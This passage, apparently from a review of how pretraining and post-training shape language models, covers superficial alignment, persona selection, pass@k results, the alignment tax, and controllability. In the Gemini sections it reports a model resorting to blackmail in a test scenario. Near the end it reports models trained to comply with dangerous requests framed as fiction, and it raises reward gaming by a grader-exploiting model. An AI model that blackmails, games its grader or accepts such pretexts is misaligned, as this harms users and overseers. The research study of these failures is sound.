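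*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, a method that changes no parameters. It places the same text, with instructions and a few example answers, in front of every question. This greatly narrowed the gap between base models and their post-trained versions. The study also found that the two kinds of model ranked the same token first at most positions in a response.

The hypothesis was hard to test because its terms had no exact definitions. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain when researchers adapt only its last layer, which converts the network's internal state into token probabilities. Adapting that layer was enough to reproduce an aligned model's safety and low toxicity, but it left a gap on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Safe behaviour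 was among the shallowest parts of alignment in this experiment, which is a reason to doubt that post-training establishes it firmly.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* uses the length of a computer program instead. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, it defines

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \big\{ \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \big\}$$

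This is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra parameters, all of which count towards its length. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many difficult tasks, a pretrained model makes this program very short. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it.

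On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without a program. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2%. An untrained network with Olmo's 7-billion-parameter design never scored above 1.1% with programs of any length the team tried, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%. The ability clearly came from pretraining, and very little information was enough to bring out much of it.

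Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) objected that models keep improving with more fine-tuning data, which shouldn't happen if a few examples expose everything. Task complexity addresses this objection by specifying a target level of performance, so the hypothesis can hold at one level and fail at a higher one. A program of a few kilobits took Olmo to 72%, an image-sized program took it to 78%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. Besides making existing performance easier to reach, post-training raised the best GSM8K score for the small model SmolLM3 from 58.4% to 82.8%, although the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

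The study's three tasks (mathematics, translation and following instructions) all tested competence. Even if the same held for values, a short program could still make a large change, since an instruction to deceive the user takes only a few words.

### The persona selection model

The superficial alignment hypothesis treats post-training as a choice of format, while the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026, treats it as a choice of character. Minder and colleagues, who build on the idea, describe a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends but still act on the same values. Recognising the speaker makes the next token easier to predict, so pretraining should teach a model to imitate many personas. Post-training then assembles the assistant from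 personas the model learned in pretraining, and the assistant inherits their values.

If post-training mainly teaches a format, training on polite answers should make the model's answers polite and change little else. If it selects a persona, each example is also evidence about who is speaking, so training on one kind of behaviour should change others that usually go with it. The people and characters in the pretraining text should then affect the assistant's values even on subjects that post-training doesn't cover, and developers should find it hard to produce a character that the pretraining text doesn't contain.

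The selection formula shows why this matters outside the training prompts. Suppose 30% of a base model's responses come from a careful persona that responds well 90% of the time, and 70% from a careless persona that responds well 20% of the time. Good responses earn a reward of 1 and others earn 0, with $\beta = 0.5$. At the optimum, good responses rise from 41% to 84%, but the careful persona's share rises only from 30% to 56%, because the careless one also learns to respond well on these prompts. If only the new shares carry over to an unfamiliar kind of prompt, the model will respond well there 59% of the time. The 84% score in training would overstate how much the model's character had changed.

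The persona selection model remains a hypothesis, and a real network may not contain separate personas with fixed shares. Minder and colleagues tested one of the model's implications by writing a persona into the pretraining text. The most exact measurements of what post-training adds come from experiments on mathematical ability.

### The pass@k dispute

Yue and colleagues asked whether outcome-based reinforcement learning gives a model abilities that it lacked before. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

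$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 256. Benchmark reports usually give pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, which doesn't distinguish an ability the model lacks from one it rarely uses.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%, while the trained model solves them in 90% and 0%. Training has raised pass@1 from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50% because the trained model never solves the second problem.

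Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems at small $k$, but their base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. In one of the team's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

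Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution used valid reasoning. On two competition problems, they also found that the base model was already likely to write the trained model's responses. They concluded that current reinforcement learning doesn't take a model's reasoning beyond what its base model can do. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did extend a model's reasoning. A model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 beat its base at every $k$ they plotted.

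Selection doesn't predict the fall at large $k$. With rewards of 1 and 0, the formula raises the odds of every correct response by the same factor, including rare ones, so pass@k could not fall for any $k$. Real training loses some correct solutions, likely because a rare solution gets no reward if it isn't sampled, while every reward for a common solution takes probability away from other responses. The explicit penalty didn't prevent this. In Yue's comparison, adding it with $\beta = 0.001$ left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably.

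Others replied that the training runs had been too short. *ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025), reported that prolonged reinforcement learning solved problems that the base model had failed to solve even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) notes that these gains came on puzzles made of letters laid out in two dimensions, where the base model did poorly. The same study built a family of artificial programming problems that required new strategies, and reinforcement learning in stages reached a 100% success rate on them.

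### What the 2026 experiments found

The broadest test of released models supports Yue's side. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 models trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. It divides each change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the gain from reaching an answer before the token limit, and reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished. Reach is the gain on problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the loss on problems that the trained model finished and got wrong in all eight.

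Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. In physics, the 16 models trained with enough tokens for the starting model to nearly always finish gained an average of 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing. The other four, trained under tighter limits, gained 7.8 points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability. One of these four was a later version of ProRL, and its entire physics gain came from finishing. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of these successes held up.

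Calling a problem out of reach after only eight failed attempts makes gains in reach easier to find, so finding only small gains is strong evidence that reinforcement learning did little to extend reach in these subjects. The finding doesn't refute ProRL's result on puzzles, which Yang didn't test. Yang's starting models had already learned to reason at length, mostly by imitating stronger models. The study therefore shows how little reinforcement learning added to earlier post-training, but it can't show how much of the ability came from pretraining.

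In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29 school mathematics problems after reinforcement learning that it had got wrong before. The original model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. According to the same study, longer training can still add modest improvements in reasoning.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in a model's responses the gain from reinforcement learning arises. Reinforcement learning had raised the pass@1 of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 competition problems. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised pass@1 to 18.4%, or nine-tenths of the full gain. Making the base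 model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, was enough to raise it to 13.2%.

Two models can therefore agree on almost every token and still differ greatly in ability, because a few early decisions redirect the rest of the response. URIAL's finding that the models agree at most positions is thus weak evidence that post-training is superficial. Zhang and colleagues also tried power sampling, which makes the base model's likeliest responses even more likely without using any reward, but it gave no consistent gain on the competition problems. Reinforcement learning had reinforced good decisions that the base model's own probabilities didn't favour.

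Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trace the loss of rare solutions to supervised fine-tuning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning directly to versions saved along the way, which raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When they first fine-tuned the model on example solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, since Yue's team also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in its mathematics experiments and still found a loss. However, Bansal's team measured only up to 32 attempts per problem, and some of the losses Yue's team found appeared only with more attempts.

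The clearest evidence that post-training can produce new abilities comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small model on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them, such as replacing "dff" with "b". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter and earned a reward only if that letter was correct. A limit of 256 tokens left too little room to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning the model solved them within 16. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step, and such combined steps never appeared in the pretraining text.

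The result also held when Qwen3-4B simplified logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the step-by-step method, using valid shortcuts in all 57. It also used a shortcut that no training problem had required, and did so correctly in seven of nine cases. In Yang's terms, some of this is finishing, because the old method might have worked with more tokens, but the shorter procedures were new.

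In this experiment, reinforcement learning led the model to discover new shortcuts, but this depended on how reductions were arranged in the pretraining text. When the researchers kept the number of reductions the same but broke up the sequences in which one reduction follows another, the shortcuts did not emerge as they had before.

### When reinforcement learning can build a new ability

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that both sides are right about different situations. She distinguishes between a model's ability to carry out each step of a solution and its chance of ever producing a complete one. To vary them separately, she taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. The test problems require two to four operations in sequence, and only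 a fully correct solution earns a reward. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

| Training before reinforcement learning | pass@1, before and after | pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations and 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both operations and 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

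In the second row, the model could perform each operation perfectly but never combined them, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reward. With a hundred examples, the model occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@64 as well as pass@1. The trained model solved test problems that it had failed 64 times before. It had learned a method from the problems it solved in training that also worked on others. The selection formula leaves out this generalisation.

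Another of Qu's models, Gemma-3-1B, seemed to contradict this. It had also mastered both operations without solving any test problems, yet its pass@1 rose from zero to 47.6% with reinforcement learning. According to the training logs, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began, and those few successes were evidently enough for the training to work.

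According to Qu, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it already solves fairly often, which fits Yue's and Yang's results. It can also extend the model's abilities when the model has the component skills but only rarely produces a complete solution. If the model never produces a solution, reinforcement learning has no effect, and the model first needs further examples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise attributes the limits of ordinary training to the lack of reward on the problems that most require a new approach.

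Qu's operations are far simpler than mathematics, and she acknowledges that testing the separate skills predicted the outcome no better than checking whether the model ever succeeded. That check is still useful, since Bansal and colleagues likewise found that base models with a higher pass@k also had a higher pass@k after reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining also made reinforcement learning more effective, but a model four times larger gained no more from reinforcement learning than the small one.

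### Which changes selection explains

Selection explains why a thousand examples, or even a prompt, can turn a base model into an assistant. It also explains most of the gains in reliability that Yang measured. It doesn't explain what a model learns by imitating a stronger one, how reinforcement learning assembles procedures from simpler skills, or why a trained model can no longer find some solutions that its base model could. The reinforcement-learning experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters. OpenAI hasn't released the base model behind o3 and the GPT-5 series, so outsiders can't measure how much reinforcement learning added to those models.

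The selection account probably fits conduct better than it fits mathematics. A base model has been trained on many examples of both honesty and deceit and can produce either, so developers seldom need to create good behaviour from nothing. But reinforcement learning might combine familiar behaviours into a new strategy for getting high scores from its grader, just as it combined rewriting rules.

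Even pure selection leaves some bad behaviour in place. Suppose 5% of a base model's responses to some kind of request are harmful, and their reward is 2 lower than that of the rest. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum reduces them to about one in a thousand, which is still nearly a thousand in a million conversations. A larger gap in reward would make them rarer but never impossible. A harmful response too rare to be sampled during training receives no penalty.

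## What the two-stage arrangement costs in capability and control

Post-training adjusts the same parameters that hold what a model learned in pretraining, so teaching a model to give better responses can damage abilities that nobody meant to change. Training in two stages also affects how easily a developer can correct a mistake, which can take hours or months.

### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

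OpenAI gave GPT-3 and its post-trained versions the same standard language tests, and Ouyang and colleagues reported clear losses on four of them. SQuAD asks questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer. DROP asks questions that require counting or arithmetic on facts in a passage. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, and the fourth test is translation from French to English. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in the prompt:

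| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column is the model that OpenAI named InstructGPT. To produce it, the team kept training on GPT-3's pretraining text during reinforcement learning, and maximised

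$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The first expectation is the usual RLHF objective, where $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts. The second is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, where $z$ is a piece of text drawn at random from the pretraining data. At each step, the team computed the parameter changes for each part and added them. It set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every response the model wrote, about two million examples in all. Contractors liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained without the extra text.

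Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model, a seemingly simpler remedy, didn't work. Raising $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model sharply reduced the reward, and scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered. This is probably because the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. It does little to protect abilities that those prompts seldom use, whereas the pretraining text covers a much wider range of abilities.

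Mixing in pretraining text didn't fully reverse the drop in benchmark scores. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and InstructGPT scored 15.2. Supervised fine-tuning alone had already lowered the score to 15.8, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause. When the team trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuAD fell slightly below GPT-3's despite the added pretraining text.

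The same remedy works for ordinary fine-tuning. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) describes drawing a share $p$ of training examples from pretraining data and the rest from the fine-tuning set. This amounts to adding the pretraining loss as a penalty, and it reduces both forgetting and overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues also wanted a low alignment tax because people have an incentive to use unaligned models if aligned ones are less capable.

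### The tax in newer models

InstructGPT's post-training was meant to make the model follow instructions, so a fall in its reading scores was easy to notice. Newer post-training also includes large amounts of mathematics and code, which can raise the overall score even if the alignment data reduces some capabilities. Comparing a model before and after post-training therefore no longer isolates the alignment tax.

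In the best recent measurements, preference training made models more capable but less safe. For *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, trained four Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on open preference data. Average accuracy on a set of general tests rose, but the models refused fewer harmful requests than they had after supervised fine-tuning. They also refused fewer harmless requests, which was an improvement.

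The researchers then repeated the training with a correction that rewarded refusing harmful requests. The model kept most of its gain in accuracy and refused more of these requests. Comparing the two runs gives a better estimate of the tax because they differ only in the correction. The tax was small at moderate strengths and grew at higher ones. A model trained to be more playful showed a similar pattern, losing a little accuracy at high settings.

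The next stage of training can also reverse a decline from the previous one. Olmo 3 Think's safety score rose by 18 points during the reinforcement learning that followed its preference training. A measurement after one stage therefore isn't enough to determine how safe or capable the finished model will be.

### Lost variety and calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers it gives a 70% probability, about 70% should be correct. Unlike the reward used in post-training, the next-token loss used in pretraining encourages calibration, because it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

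Suppose a model faces a group of yes-or-no questions that it can't tell apart, and "yes" is right for 70% of them. A calibrated base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, "yes" earns 0.7 on average and "no" earns 0.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the selection formula multiplies the odds of "yes" by $e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.1}$, or about 55, which raises its probability to 99%. After this training, the model answers 70% of the questions correctly, up from 58% when it sometimes guessed "no". The same change makes it overconfident, because it now gives a probability of 99% to an answer that is right only 70% of the time.

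InstructGPT's results on tests of social bias show a similar shift in confidence. Winogender pairs sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she" for a mechanic. Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the two sentences, in bits, where 1 means an even split and 0 means complete certainty. GPT-3 averaged 0.735, equivalent to a split of about 79 to 21. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 0.503, or about 89 to 11. The model trained with RLHF alone averaged 0.618, and the one also trained on pretraining text averaged 0.737, close to GPT-3's average.

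These sentences have no right answer, so the scores measure confidence, not calibration. They also show that the mix doesn't always protect a model. On CrowS-Pairs, a similar test about stereotypes, InstructGPT's score fell from 0.413 without an instruction to 0.243 when it was told to be respectful and unbiased, while GPT-3's fell only from 0.410 to 0.362. The instructed models seemed more certain of their choices, whether or not those choices were stereotypical.

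Reward also reduces variety, since it favours the highest-scoring response over a range of good ones. For example, Yue and colleagues measured a fall in pass@256 in 2025. Style can narrow too, as when preference training in Bhalla and colleagues' experiments made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model use more bold type, tables, emoji, dashes and horizontal lines. Nobody had asked for these, but they were more common in the preferred responses.

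### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

Pretraining decisions also limit what post-training can do. A common rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens of pretraining text per parameter gives the best base model for a fixed amount of computing. Developers now use far more tokens than that, since a small model trained for longer is cheap to run. Llama 3 8B used 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

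Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested whether extra pretraining text still helps after fine-tuning. They took versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same conversations. For each version, they chose the best learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change. The base model kept improving up to three trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the three-trillion-token version produced up to 3% fewer winning responses on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, than the 2.3-trillion-token version. It also did about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it was no better than a model pretrained on half as much text.

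The saved versions came from a single run whose learning rate fell over time, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise damaged its ability to predict web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. As pretraining continues, the base model at first improves faster than its sensitivity grows, but beyond some point the damage outweighs the improvement.

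Their mathematical model suggests why. It is a simple linear network that learns features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma_n$ lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$, but it also gives noise something more to disturb. With $d$ dimensions and noise of variance $\gamma^2$, the loss after the noise changes by at least

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2$$

If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 can still lower the loss, because the expression equals −3, but a feature of strength 0.2 raises the loss by at least 0.06. Late in pretraining, the network learns only weak features, and each one makes it more fragile without adding much.

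A smaller fine-tuning learning rate limits the damage, but the model may then learn too little of the new task. On some tasks, performance got worse with more pretraining even at the best learning rate.

This hasn't been shown to be a problem for large models. The effect appeared in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, but not in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to three trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. The experiments don't establish whether the ratio of tokens to parameters determines when the effect appears. If it does, the larger model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point. The study left reinforcement learning to later work.

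Besides the length of pretraining, another such choice is weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) pretrained nine 1-billion-parameter models with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned each on six sets of written-out reasoning. At every learning rate, more weight decay in pretraining led to better results after fine-tuning. The model that performed best after pretraining wasn't always the best after fine-tuning, so a team that judges its pretraining settings only by the base model's performance can end up with a worse fine-tuned model.

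### Moving fine-tuning data into pretraining

Developers usually save specialised data for the end of training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026) argues that this often wastes the data. The researchers, mainly at DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of general text. In some runs, they replaced up to 5% of that text with a specialised collection of 300 million tokens, repeated as needed (about 33 times at 5%). They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection, stopping when the model's loss on held-out text began to rise.

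| Specialised text | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

On proofs, the small model with early exposure beat a model three times its size that was trained on them only during fine-tuning. Early exposure raised accuracy on a mathematics test by up to six percentage points, even though the differences in loss look small. The models with early exposure also lost less general knowledge. They began fine-tuning closer to the goal and needed to change less.

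Baek and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting. In pretraining, the general text around each specialised example makes the example harder to memorise. In fine-tuning, the model trains only on specialised examples and begins to overfit after about five passes. Adding general text to fine-tuning, the remedy for forgetting, helped, but a model without early exposure still did worse with 10% general text than an early-exposed model did with none.

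Early exposure also costs more because it requires a new pretraining run. The team estimates that a specialised 1-billion-parameter model becomes cheaper than an existing 3-billion-parameter model that has been fine-tuned only after processing or generating about a trillion tokens in deployment.

The small size of alignment datasets is a serious obstacle. With 30 million tokens of music and 120 billion or more of general text, the advantage shrank and could turn negative, because the model repeated the music data too often. Adding the 30 million tokens only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better, but with three million tokens the model overfit even then. InstructGPT's written examples came to about 620,000 tokens and LIMA's to 750,000, so repeating such a set throughout pretraining would probably be a mistake. Developers who want to teach values early need far more text,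 which in practice means text written by models. The experiments also measured knowledge of a subject, and values may behave differently. Changing pretraining data to shape values can also make a model less capable.

### What controllability means

Controllability has three parts: who can change a behaviour, how quickly they can do it, and how precisely. A change is precise if it alters the behaviour in question and leaves the others alone. The Olmo 3 figures give a sense of the speed:

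| Change | Who can make it | Time needed | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | users, and companies building on the model | minutes | one conversation or product |
| New preference training | anyone with the parameters and suitable data | 18 hours on 64 GPUs for one trial run | that model and any trained from it |
| New reinforcement learning | the same, with more computing | 5 to 26 days on 224 GPUs | that model and any trained from it |
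| New pretraining | the developer of the base model | about 45 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, plus every later stage | every model built on that base |

The last row gives the main argument for leaving values to post-training. According to SemiAnalysis, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series share a base model. If that model had learned something undesirable about how an AI should behave, all of them would have started with it. Companies that build on someone else's base model also inherit what it learned. Cursor could train away habits it disliked in Kimi K2.5 but couldn't choose Kimi's pretraining text.

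Developers also have imprecise control over what a model learns in pretraining, because a document about one subject teaches it many things. One proposed remedy is to keep selected knowledge in modules that a developer can switch on or off.

### Steering with prompts

A base model continues text, so users control it by writing the start of a document that would naturally lead to what they want, which takes skill. To compare InstructGPT fairly with GPT-3, two OpenAI researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the comparison used the text that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score. Without such text, GPT-3 responded to a request in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

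In Ouyang and colleagues' toxicity tests, instructions changed InstructGPT's output more than GPT-3's. Both models completed sentences, sometimes after an instruction to be respectful and sometimes after one to be as biased and offensive as possible. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of the completions from 0 to 1. GPT-3 averaged 0.233 under the respectful instruction and 0.285 under the offensive one, while InstructGPT averaged 0.196 and 0.400. The difference between the two scores was about four times as large for InstructGPT, so post-training had given users more control in both directions.

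Giving users more control over a model can leave its developer with less, and a developer who wants the model to refuse some users has to train it to do so. Users' control over InstructGPT was also imprecise. The model often answered in English when the instruction was in another language, and it did poorly on requests that combined several conditions, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

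Prompts are the fastest way to control a model, but they don't change the model itself. A company can fix a fault the same day by adding an instruction that applies to all its users, but the fault returns as soon as someone removes it. OpenAI had to use this kind of patch in 2026.

### How a habit spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a small fault that proved hard to remove. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the word became much more common with GPT-5.4. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin".

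The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward gave higher scores to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other responses to the same problem. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Some responses with creature words then entered the supervised fine-tuning data, which strengthened the habit.

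OpenAI withdrew the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered the training data for creature words, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Employees who tested it in Codex, the company's coding tool, noticed the goblins at once, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to the prompt. Users who want the goblins back can run a command that deletes the instruction.

A single round of post-training is quick to repeat, but the companies' models are now trained on each other's outputs and those of their predecessors. A habit caused by a faulty reward can therefore pass to the next model through its training data, and fixing the reward will not remove it there. The habit of mentioning goblins was harmless and easy to search for, but a habit with no telltale word, such as agreeing too readily with users, would be much harder to find.

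### Why deleting bad examples can fail

*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated where Gemini's safety-related behaviour comes from. It compared versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining with the released models, which had gone through every stage of training. The two kinds of model behaved very similarly in tests covering moral dilemmas, harmful requests, cheating on programming tasks and 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

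Supervised fine-tuning therefore looks like the best place to intervene in these models. The team warns against applying the result to other model families or future versions of Gemini. Reinforcement learning may also have had an indirect effect. If a model trained that way wrote some of the fine-tuning responses, these models could have learned its habits from them.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) reports that deleting training examples that show unwanted behaviour often works surprisingly badly. The paper studies three traits that Gemini had after supervised fine-tuning: expressing distress when a user keeps calling its answers wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

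To find the source of the blackmail and the doubts about the date, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data and changed only which model wrote the responses. The fine-tuned model showed both behaviors when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but mostly showed neither when trained on Olmo's original responses, from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Both behaviors must therefore have come from Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses.

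The team then looked for the responses responsible. For date confusion, it selected the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date:

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | present |
| Olmo | Gemini | absent |
| removed | Gemini | present |

Blackmail showed the same pattern with 540 role-play prompts. Replacing the teacher's responses to them removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

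One explanation is that the remaining responses contain traces of the trait too faint for a filter to detect. Another, from the persona selection model, is that the remaining responses still sound like Gemini, so the network infers the rest of Gemini's character, including the parts that the filter removed. Responses from another teacher provide evidence against that character, which deletion doesn't. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but they are evidence against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from unrelated data written by a model with the same starting parameters, because the teacher and student here had different starting parameters.

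The traits also transferred differently. Distress fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, but it hardly depended on the teacher. Blackmail was the easiest to transfer. Gemini's responses to just 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, were enough to raise its rate. A developer can't assume that a method that removed one trait will remove another.

Adding a trait seems easier than removing one. The Google DeepMind team's next post, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash learned desired traits from example conversations and kept them in situations unlike the training data.

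### Tracing behaviour to individual examples

Goodfire tried to find harmful lessons in the data before training. Bhalla and colleagues worked mainly with Dolci, the Olmo team's set of about 260,000 preference pairs. They passed the responses through a model and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into features. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as a refusal or a discussion of religion. The researchers grouped related features and measured, for each pair, how much more often a group appeared in the preferred response than in the rejected one. They then took a cluster of similar pairs and compared the average difference inside it, $\bar{u}_{\mathrm{in}}$, with the average outside it, $\bar{u}_{\mathrm{out}}$:

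$$\Delta = \bar{u}_{\mathrm{in}} - \bar{u}_{\mathrm{out}}$$

Suppose refusal features are 0.30 lower in the preferred responses to requests framed as fiction, but 0.05 higher in those to other requests. Then $\Delta$ is −0.35, and training will probably make the model refuse fewer requests framed as fiction. Subtracting the average for other pairs removes general differences, such as preferred responses being longer.

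Across the groups of features, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's responses changed after preference training. For behaviours tied to one kind of prompt, which often made up about 0.1% of the data, they accounted for 58%. The test used prompts from Dolci itself, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

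The researchers used the method to find part of the reason preference training had made models comply with harmful requests. In some training pairs, the preferred response accepted a fictional excuse for a dangerous request, while the rejected response refused. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives the example of a request about making a handgun fully automatic, supposedly for a thriller. The model refused it before preference training and tried to comply afterwards.

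To correct this, Bhalla and colleagues compared removing such pairs with changing the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted concept, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If complying with a dangerous request adds 1 to a response's reward, a correction of 1 cancels that incentive and a larger one turns it into a penalty, whereas deleting data can only remove the incentive. Changing the reward was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests across all four models without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

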